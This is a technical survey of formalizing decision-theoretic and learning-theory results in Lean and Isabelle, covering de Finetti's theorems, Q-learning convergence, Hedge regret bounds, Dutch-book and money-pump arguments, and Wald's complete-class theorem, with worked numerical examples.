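A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering it doesn't change its probability. For example, an urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and after each draw you return the ball along with another of the same color. The sequence red, red, blue has probability ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and red, blue, red has probability ½ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/12. A coin whose unknown bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 gives the same probabilities.

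De Finetti's exchangeability theorem generalizes this. It states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is conditionally independent and identically distributed, like flips of a coin with an unknown bias. It explains why someone who thinks order is irrelevant can reason with a prior over an unknown parameter. (De Finetti's theorem on betting is a separate result.) The sequence has to be infinite. If an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball and we draw both in turn, the draws are exchangeable but always differ, which no prior over a coin's bias can reproduce.

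*Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (Freer, 2026) gives three proofs of the theorem. One covers all standard Borel spaces, and the other two cover real-valued sequences with finite variance. The library has over 42,000 lines and took three months to build, with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. All three proofs had to reach the same intermediate result, which provided a check on the AI's work.

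### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves its estimates from noisy experience. To prove that such estimates converge, Zhang formalized a special case of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Let z₀, z₁, … be nonnegative random errors with finite expectations. Suppose that, given the history so far, the expected value of the next error is at most

(1 − Tₙ)zₙ + C·Tₙ²,

where the step sizes Tₙ are positive, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. Then zₙ tends to 0 with probability 1.

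For example, suppose we estimate a mean by moving our estimate a fraction Tₙ of the way toward each new observation. If zₙ is the current squared error and σ² is the variance of the observations, the expected next squared error is (1 − Tₙ)²zₙ + σ²Tₙ². This is at most (1 − Tₙ)zₙ + σ²Tₙ² when Tₙ ≤ 1, so the estimate converges to the mean if the Tₙ add up to infinity, which lets it recover from a bad start, and their squares have a finite sum, which makes the noise die out.

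Zhang uses this theorem to prove that two algorithms converge with probability 1 in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The first, Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. After each step, it moves one estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Its estimates converge to the true optimal values. The second, linear temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of following a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features of the state. Its weights converge to those at which its average update is zero. These weights may give only an approximation, because the true values may not equal any weighted sum of the features.

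The main difficulty is that each state depends on the previous one, so the noise does not average to zero at every step. Zhang groups the steps into blocks and treats each block as one large step. The proof works for step sizes 1/(t+2)^ν with ν between ⅔ and 1, a restriction Zhang attributes to the method rather than the algorithms. For independent samples, any step sizes that satisfy the two conditions on the sums work.

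Both results assume that the agent collects its data with a fixed policy. For Q-learning, this policy must keep trying every action in every state, while for linear temporal-difference learning it only has to keep visiting every state. In practice, agents usually change their policy as they learn. Zhang expects that handling this case, and policy gradient methods, would require major changes to the framework.

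Zhang designed the framework without having used Lean before. The project took three months of part-time work and has about 10,000 lines of code. Zhang used Gemini and ChatGPT to explain Lean, find lemmas and prove some small ones. Earlier teams had proved Dvoretzky's related convergence theorem in Rocq and Isabelle, but had not finished deriving the convergence of Q-learning from it.

### Online learning

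Online learning makes no assumption about where the data come from. The learner repeatedly makes a prediction and then sees the outcome. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

The basic algorithm is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. It gives each of N experts the weight 1/N, follows each expert with probability proportional to its weight, and after every round multiplies the weight by exp(−η × loss), for a fixed learning rate η. Let L be the learner's total expected loss after T rounds and L* the best expert's total loss, with losses between 0 and 1. The total weight is at least the best expert's weight, exp(−ηL*)/N. By Hoeffding's lemma, it is also at most exp(−ηL + η²T/8). Comparing the two gives

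L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

With 10 experts, 10,000 rounds and the best η, the regret is at most 107, or about 0.01 per round.

Merten's team verified multiplicative weights in Rocq in 2018. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) formalizes regret bounds for Hedge and online gradient descent in Lean, but does not formalize the probabilistic part of its theory. The Formal Learning Theory Kernel includes Littlestone's theorem, which characterizes the classes learnable with a bounded number of mistakes. For example, a learner choosing among 8 possible thresholds makes at most 3 mistakes if it always follows the majority of those remaining, because each mistake rules out at least half of them.

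*Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a bound for bandits, where the learner sees only the result of the action it took. The code has no `sorry` but assumes 12 axioms about matrices. Some of these are short algebraic identities that an AI prover could probably prove.

Ordinary regret misses the lasting effects of an agent's actions. If an agent breaks a tool on the first day, ordinary regret compares it on later days with alternatives that also lack the tool. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a language agent with complete alternative procedures, each with its own history, so an alternative that never broke the tool would still have it. The paper's bound adds up several terms, including the loss from useful policies the agent never generated.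 Lean verifies that the bound follows from these terms, but someone who applies the bound to a real agent has to show that the terms are small.

### Tools for alignment theory

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to learners that choose a probability distribution over classifiers. They replace the ln k in the finite bound with the divergence of this distribution from a prior. If the prior is uniform over k classifiers and the learner chooses one of them, the divergence is ln k. These bounds exist in Lean. The maintained package FormalSLT lists them along with VC theory and methods for data that a learner monitors continuously. Its registry entry, formal-slt, mentions a "PAC-Bayes Bernstein margin shell", so users should check how general the theorems are.

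Solomonoff induction is an idealized predictor that averages over all computable hypotheses and gives shorter programs more weight. No project described here lists it, but it may exist elsewhere. Its central inequality is easy to prove for any countable list of predictors Pᵢ with weights wᵢ. The mixture M = Σ wᵢPᵢ gives every sequence x a probability of at least wᵢPᵢ(x), so

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln Pᵢ(x) + ln(1/wᵢ).

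If the true predictor has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in the mixture, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds the true predictor's by at most 100·ln 2 ≈ 69, however long the sequence. The theory of computation that defines Solomonoff's list of predictors and their weights is harder to formalize than this bound.

Learning under misspecification, where no hypothesis in the class is exactly true, has been partly formalized. The finite bound above, the multiclass bound and the regret bounds for Hedge all allow it, but Zhang and colleagues' regression theorem assumes that the true function is linear. The usual result for Bayesian learners is that beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth under suitable conditions. None of these projects lists that result, though one of Coretto's theorems may help to prove a version for maximum likelihood. It shows that an estimator converges if its objective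 function converges uniformly and the limit has a well-separated maximum, neither of which requires the model to be true. Another response to misspecification is to learn with sets of probabilities.

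## What would formal Dutch-book and money-pump theorems need?

Most of the results so far assume that an agent has probabilities, while Savage's theorem derives them from axioms about preference. Coherence arguments try to show that an agent who breaks some rule of belief or choice accepts a sure loss, or an option worse than another it could have had.

Rules for beliefs and rules for preferences need separate arguments. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If an agent's preferences form a cycle, it can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that returns it to its starting point with less money. A Dutch-book theorem therefore doesn't support preference axioms such as transitivity, although people sometimes cite it for them.

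The mathematics is easy compared with that of the earlier sections. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the definitions and in the step from "this agent would lose money" to "this agent is irrational", which no proof assistant can check.

### De Finetti's theorem

A ticket on an event pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose an agent names a price qᵢ for a ticket on each of finitely many events Aᵢ, and will buy or sell any number of tickets at these prices. If it buys sᵢ tickets on Aᵢ (a negative number means that it sells), its gain in state ω is

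Σ sᵢ(1[ω ∈ Aᵢ] − qᵢ),

where 1[ω ∈ Aᵢ] is 1 if Aᵢ happens in ω and 0 if not. A Dutch book is a choice of stakes sᵢ that makes this gain negative in every state. In 1931, Bruno de Finetti proved that the prices avoid a Dutch book exactly when they extend to a probability, meaning that some probability p has p(Aᵢ) = qᵢ for every i.

For example, suppose an agent pays £0.60 for a ticket on A and £0.60 for a ticket on not-A. It spends £1.20 and exactly one ticket pays £1, so it loses £0.20 whatever happens. If both prices were £0.40, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from the agent for £0.80 and collect £1, and the agent would again lose £0.20. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to £1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes this check for probabilities elicited from language models. The check gives only a yes or no, not a degree of incoherence, because doubling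 the stakes doubles the loss.

The theorem also depends on which states are possible. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, considers the events that Brazil, Spain and France win the next Club World Cup. At most one of them can win, so there are four possible states. If tickets paying £1 on each event are priced at £0.50, £0.40 and £0.30, the three together cost £1.20 and pay at most £1. If a formalizer treated the events as logically independent, there would be eight states, including one where all three teams win, and the same prices would extend to a probability.

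### The proof from Farkas' lemma

One direction has a short proof. If p matches the prices, the expected gain from any bet is Σ sᵢ(p(Aᵢ) − qᵢ) = 0, and a quantity with expectation 0 can't be negative in every state, so no Dutch book exists.

The other direction uses Farkas' lemma. For any matrix M and vector b, exactly one of these is true:

- some vector x with no negative entries satisfies Mx = b;
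- some vector y satisfies yᵀb < 0, and yᵀM has no negative entries.

Give M one column for each state ω, consisting of the numbers 1[ω ∈ A₁], …, 1[ω ∈ Aₙ] followed by a 1. Let b = (q₁, …, qₙ, 1). A nonnegative solution of Mx = b is then a list of state probabilities that match the prices and add up to 1. If there is no such solution, the lemma provides a vector y = (t₁, …, tₙ, c) with

Σ tᵢ1[ω ∈ Aᵢ] + c ≥ 0 for every ω, and Σ tᵢqᵢ + c < 0.

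Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

Σ tᵢ(1[ω ∈ Aᵢ] − qᵢ) ≥ −(Σ tᵢqᵢ + c) > 0 for every ω.

So a bookmaker with stakes tᵢ is sure to win, and the agent, whose stakes are −tᵢ, is sure to lose. In the example with prices of £0.60, y = (−1, −1, 1) works, since both entries of yᵀM are 0 and yᵀb = −0.6 − 0.6 + 1 = −0.2. The bookmaker sells one ticket of each kind and wins £0.20.

The state space can be infinite, because finitely many events divide it into finitely many cells and the proof can treat each cell as a state.

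### What Lean and Isabelle already have

A formal version needs few ingredients:

- Farkas' lemma, which Bei and colleagues have proved in Lean. The separation theorems in Mathlib and in Isabelle's analysis library can replace it.
- Finite sums, indicator functions and probability vectors, all of which Mathlib has.
- A definition of a Dutch book, which takes a few lines.

A search in December 2026 found no formal proof of exactly this theorem, but it did find two close relatives.

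*Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) proves in Lean that two conditions are equivalent for any finite set of gambles on a finite set of states. The first is that no combination of the gambles has a gain that is nonnegative in every state and positive in at least one. The second is that some strictly positive weights on the states give every gamble an expected gain of zero. The Lean module has about 200 lines and no `sorry`, and it uses only the standard axioms.

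Albanese presents this as de Finetti's theorem, but the condition is stricter than de Finetti's. Suppose an agent prices a ticket on A at 0 although A is possible. Selling a ticket at that price gains nothing and loses £1 if A occurs, so Albanese's condition rules the price out. De Finetti's condition allows the price because the agent faces no sure loss, and a probability with p(A) = 0 matches it.

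The repair looks easy, and a current AI prover could probably do it quickly. Albanese's proof separates the possible gains from the set of probability vectors. Separating the gains instead from the set of payoffs that are positive in every state would give de Finetti's theorem. That set is open and convex, and Mathlib has a separation theorem for such sets. Some of the resulting weights may be zero, which the theorem allows.

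The other related formalization, *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026), is in Isabelle and models a market in tickets on logical propositions. In one example, a ticket on A sells for $0.40 and a ticket on B for $0.50, while buyers offer $0.30 for a ticket on "A and B" and $0.70 for a ticket on "A or B". Someone who makes all four trades earns $0.10 whatever happens, because the payouts cancel. The entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs is dated January 12, 2026.

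Doty's theorem shows that a fixed list of trades is sure to lose exactly when its expected gain is negative under every finitely additive probability. So if an agent's prices allow no Dutch book, then for each list there is a probability under which that list doesn't lose on average. De Finetti's theorem requires a single probability that works for all lists, and proving that one exists takes a separation or minimax argument. Doty's restriction to single tickets matters less, because a list can repeat a ticket to get whole-number stakes, and any sure loss on finitely many events can be turned into one with whole-number stakes by adjusting the stakes slightly and then scaling them.

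### Infinitely many events

De Finetti's theorem still holds for infinitely many events if each bet uses only finitely many tickets. The probability p then only has to be finitely additive, meaning its values add up over finitely many non-overlapping events but perhaps not over infinitely many.

The proof replaces Farkas' lemma with the Hahn–Banach theorem. Let V be the set of gains from all possible bets, and for g in V and any constant c, define L(g + c) = c. If there is no Dutch book, no g in V has a negative supremum. The only constant in V is therefore 0, so L is well defined, and L(g + c) ≤ sup(g + c). The Hahn–Banach theorem extends L to all bounded functions on the states while preserving L(f) ≤ sup f. The extension is linear and never negative on a nonnegative function, so p(B) = L(1[ω ∈ B]) is a finitely additive probability, and it matches the prices because L is 0 on V.

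Mathlib has the Hahn–Banach theorem in this form too. But as with Savage's theorem, a formalizer would first have to define finitely additive probabilities and prove some basic facts about them. Doty's Isabelle entry already uses such probabilities for logical formulas.

The general theorem also needs part of the axiom of choice. In set theory without that axiom, the theorem is equivalent to the Hahn–Banach theorem, which implies that some sets of real numbers are not Lebesgue measurable. This is not an obstacle in Lean, where choice is a standard axiom, but `#print axioms` doesn't show whether a theorem needs choice. The command also lists choice for Albanese's finite theorem, because the proof uses classical logic, even though a finite computation can settle any particular case.

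For gambles with infinitely many possible results, the definition of a Dutch book also matters. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) distinguishes a Dutch book, which loses in every state, from a strong Dutch book, which loses at least some fixed amount ε > 0 in every state. Suppose an agent gives each n = 1, 2, 3, … probability 0 of being drawn, which finite additivity allows. A gamble that costs the agent £1/n if n is drawn then has an expected cost of 0, so the agent accepts it and loses in every state, but the loss can be arbitrarily small. De Finetti eventually required only the absence of strong Dutch books.

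The same agent figures in a dispute about countable additivity. It prices every ticket in this lottery at 0, so a bookmaker who takes all the tickets pays nothing and is sure to collect £1. This apparent argument for countable additivity requires infinitely many bets. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the loss purely theoretical because nobody could make and settle them all. De Finetti and Savage both refused to require countable additivity, which would forbid treating infinitely many possibilities as equally likely. A formalizer takes a side by choosing between finite and infinite sums in the definition of a book.

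### The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing

Financial economics has a theorem of the same form. An arbitrage is a position that costs nothing, cannot lose money and has some chance of making money. The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing states that a market has no arbitrage exactly when there is a pricing measure. A pricing measure is a probability measure that makes asset prices fair on average and assigns probability zero to the same events as the original measure.

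In *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4*, Coelho (2026) proves several versions of the theorem. With finitely many states, the proof separates the possible gains from the probability vectors, as Albanese's does. On an arbitrary probability space, the textbook proof needs an infinite-dimensional separation theorem, which Coelho avoids for single-period markets by minimizing a function.

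Let Y be the vector of gains from one unit of each asset, so that a position θ gains θ·Y. Consider

f(θ) = E[ln(1 + exp(θ·Y))].

If there is no arbitrage, every position either gains exactly zero for certain or has some chance of winning. Positions that always gain zero don't affect f, so the proof sets them aside. In every other direction f grows without limit as the position gets larger, so it has a minimum at some θ₀. The derivative there is zero, which means that

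E[w·Y] = 0, where w = exp(θ₀·Y)/(1 + exp(θ₀·Y)).

The weight w is always between 0 and 1, so multiplying the original probabilities by w and rescaling gives the pricing measure. If Y has no finite expectation, Coelho first reweights the probabilities by 1/(1 + ‖Y‖), which gives extreme outcomes less weight.

For example, suppose one asset gains 2 or loses 1 with equal probability. The minimum is at θ₀ ≈ −0.42, where w is about 0.30 for the gain and 0.60 for the loss. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives probabilities ⅓ and ⅔, so the expected gain is ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0.

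Coelho's theorem for arbitrary probability spaces covers one period and finitely many assets. With several periods, θ₀ depends on what has happened so far, so the proof needs a measurable choice of θ₀, which is the measurable selection problem again. Coelho takes this step as an explicit hypothesis. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) describes the wider library, which labels such results "reduced cores" and lists 20 of them among 804 entries.

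In October 2026, Coelho searched for other formal proofs of the theorem in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq and found only a case with one asset and two states. Albanese's book, whose preface is also dated October 2026, contains the finite one-period version.

Albanese regards de Finetti's theorem and the pricing theorem as one result, while Doty calls the pricing theorem's connection to Doty's own work "purely superficial" because the market models differ. Albanese is nearly right for finitely many states, since the two proofs differ only in which payoffs they separate from the gains. A formalizer of de Finetti's theorem could therefore reuse Coelho's separation lemmas. The file containing these lemmas also supports a theorem that represents certain risk measures as worst-case expected losses over a set of probabilities, which is close to the theory of lower previsions.

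### Bets over time

Dutch books can also target the way an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent gives E probability 0.5 and gives A probability 0.6 if E is true, but plans to lower its probability for A to 0.4 on learning E. Conditionalization would require it to stay at 0.6. David Lewis's strategy against such an agent starts by selling it three bets, each at the agent's own price:

- £1 if A and E are both true, for £0.30;
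- £0.60 if E is false, for £0.30;
- £0.20 if E is true, for £0.10.

The agent has now spent £0.70. If E is false, it gets £0.60 back. If E is true, it gets £0.20, and the bookmaker buys back the first bet at the agent's new price of £0.40. The agent loses £0.10 either way.

A formal statement has to represent the agent's plan as a function from evidence to new probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits Bas van Fraassen with noting that the strategy works only against an agent committed to such a plan, since otherwise the bookmaker doesn't know which bets to sell. It also describes Dmitri Gallow's result that agents who conditionalize can lose too, if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. The theorem must therefore assume that the possible evidence forms a partition. This takes almost no extra work in Mathlib, because a sigma-algebra on a finite set corresponds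 to a partition.

Much of the converse is already in Coelho's library. A strategy's holdings at each time depend only on the information available so far. On any probability space, if prices are always conditional expectations under one probability measure, no bounded strategy over finitely many periods is an arbitrage. This result covers an agent who sets prices by conditionalizing.

The size of the loss becomes meaningful once the agent has limited wealth. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) compares a model's current prediction with the average of the predictions it would make after an update. If D is the largest difference between the probabilities these two give to any event, the most a bookmaker can extract is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, or about 9% when D = 0.1.

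### Money pumps

*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) uses "money pump" for a mismatch between prior and later beliefs. The more common meaning concerns preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a penny, then B for C and a penny, then A for B and a penny. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it gets, and it ends up with A again, three pence poorer.

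To formalize this, let the agent rank pairs (x, m) of an item x and an amount of money m. A trading sequence is a list of pairs in which the agent strictly prefers each pair to the one before. If, for some fee ε > 0, the agent still strictly prefers the next item in the cycle after paying ε for it, at every wealth level along the way, then there is a trading sequence from (A, m) to (A, m − 3ε). If the agent instead ranks pairs by u(x) + m for some function u, this total rises with every trade, so no trading sequence returns to the same item with less money.

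Both proofs would take only a few lines of Lean. None of the projects described here includes them, but that is weak evidence that no formal proof exists, because one this short could easily be part of an unrelated project. A theorem useful to philosophers would need a richer model of the agent.

A money-pump theorem needs to model foresight, among other things. Suppose the trader leaves for good after any refusal, and the agent knows the whole scheme. The agent knows that it would accept the last offer, so taking B in the second trade means ending up with A. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse the second trade. Knowing this, it accepts the first trade and keeps C. The pump fails because the agent has paid only one penny, for something it wanted.

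A persistent trader can still exploit this agent. Suppose the trader visits three times regardless of refusals, and each time offers, for a penny, the item that the agent prefers to the one it holds. The agent accepts on the last visit. On each earlier visit, it foresees that accepting will move the final outcome one step further around the cycle for one more penny, and it prefers every such step. So it accepts all three offers and ends with A and three pence less.

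An agent can avoid the money pump through resolute choice, which means picking a plan at the start and keeping to it, even if it would later prefer to deviate. Such an agent can see that refusing every offer leaves it with A and all its money, which is better than accepting every offer. To cover resolute agents, a formal model needs plans (functions from histories to choices) and separate definitions of an agent who decides at each step and an agent who commits to a plan.

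Incomplete preferences also need separate treatment. Suppose an agent prefers A plus £1 to A but can't compare either with B. It may swap A plus £1 for B and then B for A, which leaves it £1 worse off. But nothing forces it to make these trades, and it can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one it gave up earlier. Some proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown rely on incomplete preferences. Bei and colleagues assume complete preferences, so a formalizer would have to start from Mathlib's more general preorders.

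### From a sure loss to a norm

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides each Dutch-book argument into three premises, only one of which is a mathematical theorem. The other two must connect the agent's beliefs to bets and explain why being vulnerable to a sure loss is irrational. Philosophers have attacked both.

An agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. It may also have good reason to accept two bets separately but not together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both. The usual reply is to measure the stakes in utility instead of money, but this assumes that utilities add up across bets. That assumption is easy to miss in a formal proof because it appears only as the summation sign in the definition of a gain.

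Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent prices also create opportunities for a sure gain. An agent who prices tickets on A and on not-A at £0.60 each would sell both for £1.20, pay out £1 and keep £0.20. One could therefore argue equally well that everyone ought to be incoherent. Hájek's remedy is to assume that agents accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. An agent with coherent prices of £0.50 would then also sell both tickets at £0.60, so incoherence gives no advantage in this example.

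A popular defense, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistency, since the agent values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. This fits an agent who pays £1.20 for two tickets that together are worth exactly £1, but it fits less well someone who is only 90% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard about the proof. They would accept £0.90 for a ticket that is certain to pay £1, yet their doubt seems reasonable. Richard Pettigrew suggests counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in every world that is possible as far as the agent knows. De Finetti's theorem fits either view because it takes the set of states as an input.

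Brian Hedden objects that treating a bet as fair when its expected value is zero already requires the agent's probabilities for an event and its negation to add up to 1. The premise that connects beliefs to bets therefore assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove.

The inference from loss to irrationality is hardest to defend when it concerns beliefs over time. The principle of Reflection requires an agent to defer to its own future beliefs, and a bookmaker has a Dutch-book strategy against anyone who violates it. But David Christensen imagines someone who has taken a drug that will convince them within an hour that they can fly. They shouldn't defer to that belief now, even though a bookmaker could exploit the difference between their present and future beliefs. So a checked proof that an agent is exploitable can't by itself show that the agent is irrational.

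The argument is more convincing as a conditional. If an agent judges bets by their expected utility and its beliefs violate the probability axioms, then it will approve of every bet in some set that together guarantees a loss. Lean could check this statement in full. Concluding that all rational agents, or all sufficiently capable AI systems, have coherent beliefs still requires arguing that they judge bets this way and would correct the fault.

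## What would a formal complete-class theorem need?

Dutch-book arguments depend on a bookmaker whom the agent may never meet. The complete-class theorem, proved by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, supports a similar conclusion without one. Roughly, it states that if an agent's decision rule is not the best rule for any prior, then some other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. In *Complete Class*, abramdemski (2018) prefers this to Dutch books and money pumps as a foundation for Bayesian decision-making, because it shows that a better rule exists for the problem the agent actually faces.

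With finitely many parameters, the theorem should be easy to formalize. The general version also needs a topology on randomized rules, which Mathlib seems to lack. Neither admissibility nor complete classes appear in Mathlib's documentation on risk or in Coretto's summaries of three general statistics libraries from 2026. The discussion below relies on copies of Mathlib's documentation that web searches returned in December 2026, some of them months old.

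### Admissible rules and the risk set

A decision rule is a Markov kernel from data to actions, which Mathlib calls an estimator. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher at any parameter and is lower at one or more. A rule is admissible if no rule dominates it. A complete class is a set of rules such that every rule outside the set is dominated by a rule inside it.

These definitions would take a few lines of Lean. Mathlib's `<` on functions already means "at most as large everywhere and smaller somewhere", so domination is `<` between risk functions.

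With finitely many parameters, a rule's risks form a vector, and the risk set is the set of all such vectors. In the earlier example, a signal matches the parameter θ with probability 0.8, and a wrong guess costs 1. Writing the risk at θ = 0 first, the four rules that don't randomize are

- always guessing 0: (0, 1);
- following the signal: (0.2, 0.2);
- always guessing 1: (1, 0);
- doing the opposite of the signal: (0.8, 0.8).

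Randomizing among them can produce any pair of risks in the quadrilateral with these corners. The admissible rules are those whose risks lie on its two lower-left edges, which run from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) and then to (1, 0). From any other point, the agent can lower one risk without raising the other.

A prior that gives θ = 0 probability 0.8 assigns the point (x, y) an average risk of 0.8x + 0.2y. This average is 0.2 everywhere on the first edge and higher in the rest of the risk set, so every rule on that edge is Bayes for this prior. Likewise, every rule on the second edge is Bayes for the prior that gives θ = 0 probability 0.2. For priors strictly between these two, following the signal is the only Bayes rule.

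### The finite case

If there are finitely many parameters and all risks are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. The proof has four steps.

1. Let r be the rule's risk vector, S the risk set, and Q the set of points that are lower than r in every coordinate. Since the rule is admissible, Q and S don't overlap.
2. S is convex because agents can randomize, and Q is convex and open. The separation theorem therefore gives a nonzero vector w with w·q < w·s for every q in Q and s in S.
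3. No coordinate of w is negative. Otherwise, lowering that coordinate of q would make w·q as large as we like. So we can rescale w to add up to 1, which makes it a prior.
4. Q contains points as close to r as we like, so w·r ≤ w·s for every s in S. The rule is therefore Bayes for w.

The main lemma is in Mathlib's *Separation Hahn-Banach theorem*. The rest is the linearity of risk under randomization and some algebra with finite sums.

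To show that the Bayes rules form a complete class, we also need, for each inadmissible rule, an admissible rule that dominates it. If there are finitely many signals and actions too, S is the convex hull of finitely many points, and Mathlib's *Topological properties of convex sets* includes a proof that such a set is compact. By the extreme value theorem, which is in Mathlib's *Compactness of a closed interval*, some rule then has the lowest total risk among those at least as good as the given rule at every parameter. This rule is admissible because any rule that dominated it would have a lower total. Starting from (0.8, 0.8), this gives (0.2, 0.2).

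A formalizer could easily leave out this last part, because "every admissible rule is Bayes" sounds like the whole theorem. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives an example with one parameter and no data, where the agent names a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and loses that amount. Halving the number always reduces the loss, so no rule is admissible. "Every admissible rule is Bayes" is then vacuously true, but the Bayes rules don't form a complete class, because there are none.

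The proof does not depend on what the parameters represent. As abramdemski notes, they could be people, with each person's loss in place of a risk. Then, by the theorem, every Pareto optimal choice minimizes some weighted sum of people's losses, so one lemma about convex sets could serve both decision theory and social choice.

### Priors with zero weights

The prior obtained from the separation theorem may give some parameters zero probability. For the rule that always guesses 0, the prior could put all its probability on θ = 0, although any prior that gives θ = 1 a probability of at most 0.2 would also work.

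A rule that is Bayes for such a prior can be inadmissible. Suppose we change the example so that a signal of 1 appears only when θ = 1, and then with probability 0.8. Always guessing 0 is Bayes for an agent certain that θ = 0. Its risks are (0, 1), but following the signal has risks (0, 0.2) and dominates it. If the prior gives every one of finitely many parameters positive weight, a Bayes rule is always admissible, since a dominating rule would have a lower average risk. A Bayes rule is also admissible if all Bayes rules for the prior have the same risks, a standard fact in lecture notes from the Hebrew University.

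*Complete Class* describes the prior from the separating hyperplane as giving every world positive probability, but that takes a further argument. When S is the convex hull of finitely many points, linear programming supplies one. Minimize the total risk Σ sᵢ over all s in S with sᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every i. Since r is admissible, the minimum is at r. Strong duality, which Bei and colleagues have proved in Lean, then gives numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

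Σ (1 + λᵢ)sᵢ ≥ Σ (1 + λᵢ)rᵢ for every s in S.

The weights 1 + λᵢ are all positive, and dividing them by their sum gives the prior. For r = (0, 1), we can take λ = (3, 0), which gives weights 4 and 1, so the prior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

With infinitely many actions, an admissible choice may not be Bayes for any positive prior. A comment by jessicata on abramdemski's post gives an example with squared error. In a simple version, θ is 0 or 1, there is no data, and the agent names a number y and loses (y − θ)². If θ = 1 has probability p, the best choice is y = p. Naming 0 is admissible, because nothing else has zero loss at θ = 0, but it is Bayes only for p = 0, which is not a positive prior.

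### Infinitely many parameters

An admissible rule need no longer be Bayes for any prior. Suppose X is normally distributed with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The estimate X has risk 1 for every θ. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance K, the best estimate is KX/(K + 1), with average risk K/(K + 1). The estimate X is therefore worse by 1/(K + 1), which is only 0.01 when K = 99. It is extended Bayes, meaning that for every ε > 0 its average risk is within ε of the minimum under some prior, but it is not Bayes for any prior.

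These priors also show that X is admissible, by Blyth's method. Suppose another rule dominated X. Risks are continuous, so its risk would be lower than X's by at least some c > 0 on an interval of some length d. For large K, the prior's density there is about 0.4/√K, so the average gain would be at least about 0.4cd/√K. But no rule can improve on X by more than 1/(K + 1) on average, which is less than 0.4cd/√K when K is large enough.

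The argument fails in three dimensions because the prior weight of a fixed region shrinks like 1/K^1.5, faster than the possible gain, which shrinks like 3/K. Charles Stein proved that X is inadmissible in this case, although it is still a limit of Bayes rules.

The continuity hypothesis is easy to omit. Simon Fraser University's *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* first states that every Bayes rule with finite Bayes risk is admissible if the prior's density is positive everywhere, and adds only after the proof that the risks must be continuous. Without continuity, another rule could be better at just a single point, which has prior probability zero.

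Duanmu and Roy quote a general version of Wald's theorem. If the set of rules is compact in some topology that makes the risk at each parameter lower semicontinuous, then for every rule, some extended Bayes rule is at least as good. A formal proof that admissible rules are extended Bayes or Bayes would involve these steps.

A formal complete-class theorem would need a topology on rules. Suppose the actions form a compact metric space and all the data distributions have densities with respect to one probability measure ν. A rule then corresponds to a joint distribution, in which we draw the data from ν and the action from the rule. Convergence of these joint distributions gives a topology on rules. None of the projects described so far lists such a topology.

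**Compactness.** Mathlib's *Prokhorov theorem* gives conditions under which a set of probability measures is compact, and the AFP has a version in Hirata's *Prokhorov's Theorem*. Both cover measures, not Markov kernels, but if the data space is well behaved, a formalizer could apply either one to the joint distributions and then use Mathlib's disintegration theorem to recover a decision rule from a limit.

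**Lower semicontinuity.** The risk of a limiting rule must not exceed the limit of the risks. This holds if the loss is lower semicontinuous in the action. The proof needs care because convergence of measures guarantees convergence only for integrals of continuous functions, and the densities may not be continuous. This lemma would probably need a new formal proof.

A formal proof would need a **minimax theorem**. Let F(δ, π) be the average risk of rule δ under prior π, minus that of the admissible rule. No δ makes F negative by a fixed margin for every π, so the infimum over δ of the supremum over π is at least 0. A minimax theorem lets us swap the infimum and supremum, so for every ε > 0 there is a prior under which the admissible rule's average risk is at most ε above the infimum over all rules.

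*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) mentions that Wald had already extended von Neumann's minimax theorem to some infinite-dimensional problems. Mathlib has Sion's more general theorem, which requires only semicontinuity instead of continuity, with a proof based on *Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988). One version allows infinite values, which suits Mathlib's risks because they range from 0 to ∞. But subtraction on that range stops at 0, so 0.2 − 0.8 = 0 and F would never be negative. A formalizer should convert the risks to real numbers first.

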